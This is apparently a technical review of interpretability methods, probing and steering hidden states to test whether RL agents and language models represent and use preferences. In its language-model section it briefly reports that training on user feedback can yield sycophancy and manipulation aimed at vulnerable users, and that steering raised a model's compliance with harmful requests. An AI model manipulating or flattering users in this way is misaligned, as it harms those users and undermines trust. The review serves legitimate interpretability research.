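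In an agent with memory, we can remove only what it has carried over from earlier steps, which is less disruptive than deleting information at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues did this by setting the previous value of certain memory channels to zero and letting the network recompute them from the current observation, which keeps the activations closer to those in training. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. Applied to a preference, the same edit would test whether the agent relies on what it remembers about a person.

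### The best direction for reading can be poor for steering

Suppose one unit in the agent's network equals the human's anger plus the brightness of the screen, and another equals the brightness alone. The best probe for anger subtracts the second unit from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The second unit contains nothing about anger and is useful only for cancelling the brightness. Angry and calm states differ on average only in the first unit, so the difference between their averages is (1, 0).

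Steering along (1, −1) raises the anger reading, but it also lowers the brightness unit, which may affect whatever else the agent uses that unit for. Steering along (1, 0) makes the change that normally comes with anger.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

direction(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

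Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ describes how the hidden states vary within a class, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes the formula ignore more of that variation. If brightness has a variance of 1 within each class and anger has none, the formula gives the direction (1 + λ, −1). This is close to the probe's direction, (1, −1), when λ is tiny and approaches the direction (1, 0) as λ grows.

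One study tested steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. A stronger push always changes more, so the study compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best directions for reading a concept had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between the two classes' average hidden states had AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.89. Yet steering worked best closer to that difference in averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

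The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best reading direction steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in averages. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the difference in averages, and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% stronger. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for reading and steering, so it may not be a general feature of sentiment.

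Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B when a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's. Probes predicted which side the model would follow with up to 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were worded. But at the layer they edited, adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised the share of coherent answers that followed the developer from 13.2% to only 15.6%. Adding the average of four directions, each from a probe for one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

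None of the four probes worked nearly as well as their average, possibly because each probe also picked up details of its own conflict, such as the format of lists, and averaging cancelled some of these out. The same could apply to preferences, so it seems worth fitting separate probes for different people or situations and steering with their average.

The study also shows why a researcher should look at the behaviour as well as the score. In one setting, 27.6% of answers counted as following the developer, but 98.3% of all answers were repetition loops. The equivalent in the apple game would be an agent that switches the fence on early because it is now pressing every button.

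### Probes that fit noise

A probe can also choose a useless direction because of how the researcher fitted it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. If the hidden state is described by uncorrelated components, the probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the label, and another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that hardly moves. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

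The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B by swapping the birth years of famous people. For each person, they replaced the hidden state's value along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in a different decade, then checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The probe without a penalty had the lowest error on its training data, but swapping along its direction was no better than doing nothing (a squared error of 13.7 in both cases). A probe with a well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the best result of 6.4, which came from a direction trained specifically to make the swaps work.

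Testing on held-out data would have revealed this problem in Llama but not in the other network, a small transformer that tracks the probabilities of hidden states. In the transformer, the probe without a penalty also predicted held-out examples better, but steering with it had almost no effect.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions. That makes sense, but the researcher has to measure the final effect on fresh episodes, because the best of a dozen candidates will look better than it is on the data used to pick it. For their main results, Emneby and colleagues fit, chose and tested on the same data. Their theory also doesn't cover classifiers, which is what most probes for preferences are.

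A failed steering attempt is therefore hard to interpret. When edits to Allchin's automaton agents worked no better than random ones, the probe may just have found a direction that was useful for reading the preference but poorly suited to steering the agent.

### Edits that create impossible states

A successful edit can also mislead if it puts the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens, even with swapping. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. In the apple game, if the human gets angry only at more than 6 apples, an edit that adds anger at 1 apple creates a combination the agent has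 never encountered.

An intervention can put the hidden state into a form that the agent doesn't normally produce. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers don't respond to the unusual part. In other cases, it activates parts of the network that are normally inactive, and these may happen to produce the expected behaviour. The researcher would then see the predicted result from a mechanism that the agent doesn't use without the intervention.

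In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether successful edits can depend on pathways the model doesn't normally use. They planted extra pathways in four language models that were inactive on all the normal test prompts, then switched them off to see which edits depended on them. To make the edits, they used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that swaps produce the desired output. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the most visible kinds of planted pathway were responsible for most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps. Measuring how far an edited state was from its nearest natural neighbours didn't identify the misleading cases.

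The problem seems much rarer in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful edits in the GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on individual units being outside their normal range. But when the search wasn't allowed to use the genuine direction in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity in later layers. Liu and Chen treat these as possible cases that haven't been confirmed.

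The risk is greatest when a researcher trains the direction to produce the behaviour they hope to see. A direction for anger should therefore come from labels for anger, not from attempts to trigger the fence. Keeping the edited readings within their natural range also helps, although it doesn't rule out unnatural combinations of readings.

### A proposed test for the apple game

Wichers didn't intervene on the gridworld agents, so this experiment is a proposal. If the agent uses the preference, raising the represented anger while the human is calm should make the agent turn on the fence too early, and lowering it when the human is about to get angry should make the agent turn on the fence too late.

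The preference label that Wichers used would give a poor direction for this intervention, because it groups angry humans with those the fence has scared away, and the agent needs the fence only for the angry ones. The fence is most useful just before the human gets angry, so a better label would be whether the human will get angry within the next few steps if the agent keeps collecting apples. This label would exclude states in which the human has gone.

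The researcher would then compare the probe's direction with the difference in averages, choose one using some episodes and test it on others. The average readings for calm humans and for humans about to get angry set the natural size of the edit. The researcher has to repeat the edit at every step if the agent has no memory, but a single edit might be enough for a recurrent agent. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues that in recurrent models such an edit must produce the intended course of later events, and that the result must differ from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

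The main measurement is how many apples the agent has when the fence comes on, compared with the same episode without the edit. This is a better measure than the agent's next action. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robot control, points out that the same change in action can have different effects in different states, so the right steering direction generally depends on the state. In the apple game, going to the fence means moving left if the button is on the left and right if it is on the right.

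| Edit | When | Prediction if the agent uses represented anger |
|---|---|---|
| Raise anger | The human is calm | The fence comes on with fewer apples collected, and the agent pays for it longer |
| Lower anger | The human is about to get angry | The fence comes on late or not at all, and the agent loses more apples |
| Random direction of the same size | Both | No consistent change in timing |
| Lower expected reward | The human is calm | Less change in timing than from raising anger |
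| Raise anger in the no-incentive agent | The human is calm | The agent still doesn't use the fence |

### Steering before the last layer

Wichers probed the last hidden layer, which is an awkward place to steer. In a standard deep Q-network, each Q-value is a weighted sum of that layer, so the effect of steering on it is simple arithmetic:

change in Q(action) = strength × (weights for that action · v)

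Suppose the fence button is on the left. The agent's Q-values are 5.0 for moving left and 5.5 for moving right, so it moves right. If each unit of edit strength adds 0.3 to the Q-value for left and 0.1 to the Q-value for right, the agent will move left once the strength exceeds 2.5. Almost any direction changes the action at some strength, so the size of the edit matters. If the readings for calm humans and for humans about to get angry differ by 4, a strength of 2.5 is realistic. If they differ by 1, the edit would have to be far larger than the changes that normally occur in the hidden state, and its success would be weak evidence about the agent's normal behaviour.

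The same equation shows that a direction with no effect on any of the three Q-values can't affect the action, however well it predicts anger. Wichers's probe did much better on the whole layer than on the three Q-values. If the agents had the standard design, the probe may have used some information from the layer that the output layer doesn't use. The gap isn't a precise measure of this, because the probe on the Q-values might have done better with more than 50 labels. The network could still have used that information in an earlier layer to compute the Q-values, so the researcher should steer earlier layers as well.

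### Ruling out expected reward and apple count

An angry human lowers the reward that the agent can expect, and the agent may go to the fence whenever its expected reward drops. To test this, the researcher fits a second direction that predicts the highest Q-value, using states where the human is equally calm but the expected reward differs for other reasons, such as the distance to the apple button. The researcher then steers along this direction far enough to lower the highest Q-value by as much as the anger edit does. If the fence comes on as early as it does after the anger edit, the effect isn't specific to anger.

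It also helps to remove the expected-reward component from the anger direction and steer with the remainder. If almost nothing remains, the two directions are too similar to separate, and the researcher needs training episodes in which anger and reward do not vary together.

The edits shouldn't change unrelated behaviour much. On its way to the fence or the apples, the agent should still walk straight to the button and press it only when it gets there. Following Sadeghi and Becker, the researcher could choose the strength of the edit along each direction so that all the edits disturb this behaviour equally, then compare their effects on the fence.

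Swapping can separate anger from the apple count in the version of the game with two kinds of human. Steering can't easily do this because anger and the count normally rise together. With 5 apples, the human with a limit of 3 is angry and the human with a limit of 6 is calm. The researcher takes the reading from a run with the first human and puts it into a run with the second, at the same apple count and with everything else on the screen as similar as possible. If the direction only encodes the number of apples, both runs have the same reading and the swap changes nothing. If the agent goes to the fence after the swap, the direction must encode something about the human.

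That something could be which human it is rather than how angry the human is. A second pair of runs, with 2 apples, would help distinguish the two, because both humans are calm at that number. The reading along a direction for anger should be about the same in both runs, while the reading along a direction for the human's identity should differ as much as it did with 5 apples.

To complete the test, the researcher would erase the anger information, confirm that a new probe can't find it, and check whether the agent still turns on the fence at different times for the two humans. If the timing becomes the same for both but the agent collects apples as well as before, it needed the information for the fence and for little else. As a control, deleting the same number of random directions should leave the difference in timing intact. These tests are worth repeating on several trained agents, since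 the same kind of edit can work far better on one than on another, as it did in Allchin's experiment.

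## Applying the tests to language models

Researchers who probe for preferences now often probe language models, because developers train these models partly on what people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, much as they compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues, and training then rewards the model for the kind of reply they chose. Learning about the human helped the apple-collecting agent only indirectly, whereas a language model's reward comes from the preferences themselves, so it would be surprising if its hidden state contained nothing about them. Before probing, a researcher has to decide whose preferences to look for.

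### Whose preferences

| Target | Where the labels come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | The model repeatedly picks one of two tasks | It picks a maths problem over formatting a table |
| The feedback used in training | Annotators' comparisons, users' ratings, or a formula that stands in for them | Annotators choose the warmer of two replies |
| The wishes of the current user | What this user asks for, or reports later | This user wants two blunt sentences |

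A language model's choices, its raters' preferences and its users' preferences usually agree, because training pushes the model to choose what raters like, and raters mostly try to reward what users want. A probe trained to predict one will therefore often predict the others, as in the apple game.

Feedback can conflict sharply with users' interests, even when the users give it themselves. Williams et al. (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, found that training on user feedback can produce sycophancy aimed at the users most vulnerable to it. Such a model can probably tell which users will reward a harmful reply, so a probe for expected feedback could be very accurate on it. As with the fence-building agent, that accuracy wouldn't be evidence that the model serves its users.

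### A probe for the model's own choices

The most thorough recent study, by Gilg and colleagues, is about the model's own choices. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B many pairs of tasks, let the model choose which to do, and fitted a utility to each task so that

P(model picks A over B) = Φ(utility of A − utility of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal utilities give a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%. A linear probe then predicted each task's utility from the hidden state at the end of a prompt containing only that task. Since this prompt offers no choice, the probe can't succeed by detecting which option the model is about to name.

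On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. On topics left out of the probe's training data, it was 0.834 and 0.872. Leaving out topics matters because, if the model likes maths, a probe could do well just by recognising maths problems. When the researchers deleted the probe's direction from Gemma's hidden states and trained a new probe, the new one predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on unseen ones. A high correlation on familiar topics can therefore come from topic cues alone.

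The study is strongest on labels, because the researchers changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks fixed. In one test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography in which a single sentence expressed a liking or dislike for something, such as talks on AI. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. They also tried prompts such as "You hate cheese" with a maths problem about cheese, which sets the subject against the type of task. Changes in the probe's score still correlated at 0.86 with changes in the model's choices.

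However, the prompt states these preferences, so a good enough text encoder could also predict them. As an input baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe for the same utilities on the output of the text encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The hidden-state probe did better in both models, and its lead grew on unseen topics. The appendix shows the encoder's scores only in a plot, so the size of the lead is hard to judge precisely.

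The clearest difference came from a persona that enjoys cruelty. The researchers wrote Gemma's replies in advance, read its hidden state at the end of each one, and compared the average scores for harmful and benign content.

| What the probe reads | Harmful minus benign, default assistant | Harmful minus benign, evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's hidden state | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

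Gemma's score reversed, while the encoder's gap only shrank, by about two-thirds. Nobody had trained the encoder to play a character, so the persona's description explains a good part of the shift. The reversal also occurred only at this position in Gemma. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrowed without changing sign. At the end of the user's message, the encoder separated harmful from benign requests better than the hidden state did.

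A language model fine-tuned to predict the utilities from the persona and the task together would be a stronger baseline than an off-the-shelf encoder.

### Comparing models and personas

A model before its feedback training is the nearest equivalent of the no-incentive agent. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the research, compares Gemma with and without instruction training. Probes predicted the trained model's preferences on unseen topics with a correlation of 0.82 from its hidden states, 0.63 from those of the version without instruction training, and 0.35 from a small text encoder.

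The gap between 0.82 and 0.63 suggests that later training made the preferences easier to read, but the two probes also read different positions. The probe on the trained model read a marker at the start of the model's turn, while the probe on the earlier version read the last word or word fragment of the prompt. Training may only have taught the model to gather information at that marker, as the author acknowledged in the comments. After a reader objected to the small encoder, the author also tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which came close to the earlier version of Gemma. So a good description of the text provided most of the information that version's hidden states did.

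The same reader suggested a better comparison, in which probes on each of two models are trained to predict both models' preferences. If each model's hidden states predict its own choices best, neither a better text representation nor an easier set of labels can explain the pattern. This comparison only works if the two models have quite different preferences.

Changing a model's persona allows a version of this test within one model, and the results are mixed. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's hidden states in one persona and tested them on its hidden states in another. For all 42 ordered pairs of personas, the probe predicted the second persona's preferences better than the first persona's preferences did, so the hidden states contain some information about the active persona's preferences. But across the 30 pairs that left out the default assistant, the probe's predictions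 had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. When the two personas' preferences differed, the probe still predicted much of what it had learned from the first.

With the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, training the probe on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71. This improvement would be expected if the probe trained on one persona had picked up features peculiar to that persona.

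The probes did much worse when the persona came from fine-tuning. The researchers trained a version of Qwen to behave sadistically. Probes trained and tested on the same version had correlations of 0.94 and 0.71, but applying each probe to the other version gave correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. A developer who trained a probe on a well-behaved model and relied on it after further training could get almost no useful information from it.

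Gilg and colleagues don't report a description length or results from an untrained network or a control task. The untrained network is probably the most important omission, because a probe on the second of Gemma's 62 layers already had a correlation of about 0.6. Reaching that correlation seems to require little processing of the text, and probing an untrained copy of Gemma would show whether it requires training the model.

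### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what Gemma does. They added it to the hidden states at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Varying the strength from one extreme to the other raised the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.01 to 0.99, while a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the largest strength after seeing the results, and some of the 150 test pairs shared tasks with the pairs they had used to choose the layer. The effect is so large that neither problem is likely to change the conclusion.

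The layer made a big difference. In the earlier write-up, steering with a probe from layer 31, the best layer for reading preferences, shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points. In the later study, the effect was largest at layer 23. The two experiments used different task pairs, so the layer may not account for the whole improvement, but a researcher who steers only where the probe is most accurate could easily miss the effect.

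Steering hardly worked in Qwen. Gemma's choice probabilities moved by 0.94 at slightly below the maximum strength, while Qwen's moved by at most 0.06, even though the probe on Qwen was more accurate. Much stronger edits also had little effect. The pilot used only ten pairs, and Qwen routes each word through a few of its many subnetworks, which can make steering along a single direction less effective. So the result doesn't show that Qwen's choices are independent of its representation of the preference, but the evidence for the causal claim currently comes from Gemma.

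Deleting the direction from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, while deleting a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. Gemma's choices therefore don't depend on this one direction. The result doesn't show that Gemma can choose without representing its preferences, because new probes could still read them after the deletion. Testing whether its choices depend on that information at all would require a fuller erasure, like that of Elazar and colleagues.

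Swapping whole hidden states shows how easily a preference can be confused with a plan to pick an option. The researchers took Gemma's state at the end of a prompt with two tasks and inserted it into a prompt with the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice about 84% of the time in one set of tests. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, inserting the state still reversed the choice about 31% of the time. The state therefore partly encoded which position to choose, regardless of the task there.

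### Preference or approval

Even the successful steering leaves open what the direction represents. Pushing Gemma along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, but strong positive steering also made the model turn down work as beneath it. Gilg and colleagues therefore argue that the direction does not encode willingness to obey.

A broader kind of approval seems harder to rule out. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B judge 175 statements about values and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. A state's position along this direction correlated with the model's verdict at 0.89. When the model judged simple claims about alphabetical order, positions along this direction also correlated at 0.995 with positions along a separate direction for truth. Steering changed the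 model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana".

The direction in Gemma behaves somewhat similarly. By default, it scored true claims 1.9 standard deviations above false ones, and telling the model to be a compulsive liar changed the difference to −1.84. Gemma may therefore represent something like "this fits what I would endorse in this role", with task preferences as one example. A probe for human satisfaction could pick up this signal and measure whether the model endorses a reply instead of whether the person likes it.

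The evil persona also shows why evidence that a probe tracks the model's preferences isn't enough to show that it tracks human preferences. Human feedback presumably helped make Gemma avoid harmful requests, so its default choices partly resemble what people want. Under the evil persona, the model's choices changed but people's wishes didn't, and the probe's predictions followed the model's choices. This is a success for a probe of the model's preferences, but it would be a serious failure for a probe of human preferences.

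### Reading feedback from activations

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for the feedback used in training. In their main experiment, they trained three small language models to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from VADER, a dictionary in which people rated words from −4 to 4:

reward = sum of the words' ratings / 5, limited to between −10 and 10

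Because the reward is a known formula, the researchers could compare the reward with a probe's predictions word by word. They recorded activations from the five layers that training changed most and passed them through sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent activations with a small number of active features. These features are often easier to interpret than the activations themselves.

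The researchers also computed the probe's labels from the activations. For example, they used the sentences "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The label for "great" is the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and the label for "awful" is minus its distance from "okay". The model's activations therefore determine the size of each label, but the researchers, who already know which word is positive, supply the sign. The distance also includes every other difference between the two words, such as how common they are.

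The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings. Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with the right sign (%) | Negative words with the right sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4 | 92.2 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
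| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4 | 84.2 |
| Untrained probe | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

The best tau, 0.093, means that the probe ranked about 55% of word pairs correctly. This is barely better than guessing, though Marks and colleagues call it a high correlation. The tau is also hard to reconcile with the last two columns. If half the words were positive, getting that many signs right would give Pythia-160m a tau above 0.35, even if the probe ordered the words within each sign at random. The two measurements may have used different or very unbalanced sets of words.

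The correct signs don't show that the models learned the feedback either. A language model can usually distinguish "great" from "awful" before anyone rewards it for writing positive reviews. The untrained probe in the table has random weights but is applied to a trained model, so it only shows how well guessing does. The missing comparison is the same probe on each language model before fine-tuning.

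### Why 99.9% accuracy was uninformative

Marks and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, to make them helpful and harmless, and separately on a dataset that favours toxic replies. Probes then classified texts as positive or negative with 99.8% to 100% accuracy. Another language model had written these texts by rewriting dataset entries as positive, neutral and negative versions. The versions probably differed plainly in wording, so a classifier trained on the text alone might have done as well, but the paper doesn't report one. Kirin's corrected score of 61.5% on HH-RLHF suggests that real human choices are much harder to predict.

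In the toxicity task, the researchers labeled toxic text negative for the harmless models and positive for the toxic ones. But a two-way probe works equally well with its labels swapped. If every model represented toxicity and none represented which kind of text had earned reward, the probes would still have scored near 100% on both tasks.

The paper includes one small comparison with a model before fine-tuning. GPT-4 described the 50 features that matched best between two autoencoders. For the fine-tuned Pythia-70m, 21 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the original. Marks and colleagues warn that the input texts were all film reviews, which probably skewed the descriptions.

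They also switched off the features that GPT-4 labeled as relevant to the task. Average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. The paper reports no control that switches off the same number of random features, so even the larger drop could come from general damage to the model.

Modifying the reward would give a much clearer answer. A researcher could reverse the ratings of a random half of the words, so that "great" might lose reward and "dreadful" might earn it. The researcher would train one copy of a model with these ratings and another with the other half reversed instead, then run the same texts through both. If "great" moves towards rewarded words in one copy and away from them in the other, its ordinary meaning can't explain the difference. Training a probe to predict the actual rewards on some words and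 testing it on others would be of little use, because there would be no way to tell from a new word whether its rating had been reversed.

Real feedback doesn't come with a formula, so researchers first have to work out what it could have taught the model. *What's in My Human Feedback* uses sparse autoencoders to separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. This could help researchers choose labels. If the two replies to each question are equally polite, for instance, their ratings can't reveal a preference for politeness.

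### The wishes of a particular user

Other methods use hidden states to predict which text people would prefer. This is different from predicting what the current user wants. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues studied language models that judge the quality of text. Linear probes trained on contrasting pairs of prompts gave better judgements than traditional methods across models from four families. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information that the models' answers don't fully use. Showing that the hidden states contain more than a capable reader could get from the text would require an input baseline.

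In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi use a language model's hidden states to change what it writes. Their method builds on earlier work that trains a value function, which works like a probe for how good a reply will be, and edits the hidden state to raise the predicted quality. Such edits might improve replies without showing that the model represented anyone's preferences beforehand, because the value function is trained on human choices and could itself learn which edits lead to text that people like.

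Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used probes to predict a model's own choices, in this case whether it would follow its developer or its user. A model may represent a user's wish accurately and still follow the developer.

A researcher can separate the targets by keeping the reply fixed and changing the user. Suppose two people share the same poem, but one wants blunt criticism and the other wants encouragement. The researcher adds the same encouraging reply to both conversations and reads the hidden state at the end of each.

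| What the probe follows | User who wants criticism | User who wants encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| This user's satisfaction | Low | High |
| Approval from annotators who usually like encouragement | High | High |
| The model's own liking for encouraging replies | High | High |

Adding a blunt reply to both conversations should reverse the first row. The annotators' approval and the model's liking may also depend on the user, so the researcher should measure both and test the probe on cases where they differ from the user's own report.

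The input baseline should be a capable text model that reads the whole conversation, and the main comparison should be with the probed model before feedback training. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher can swap the probe's reading between the two conversations and see whether the next reply becomes blunter or kinder. If users state their wishes outright, the text baseline will probably predict them so well that the hidden state adds little. Users who reveal what they want only through their reactions to earlier replies would make a better test.
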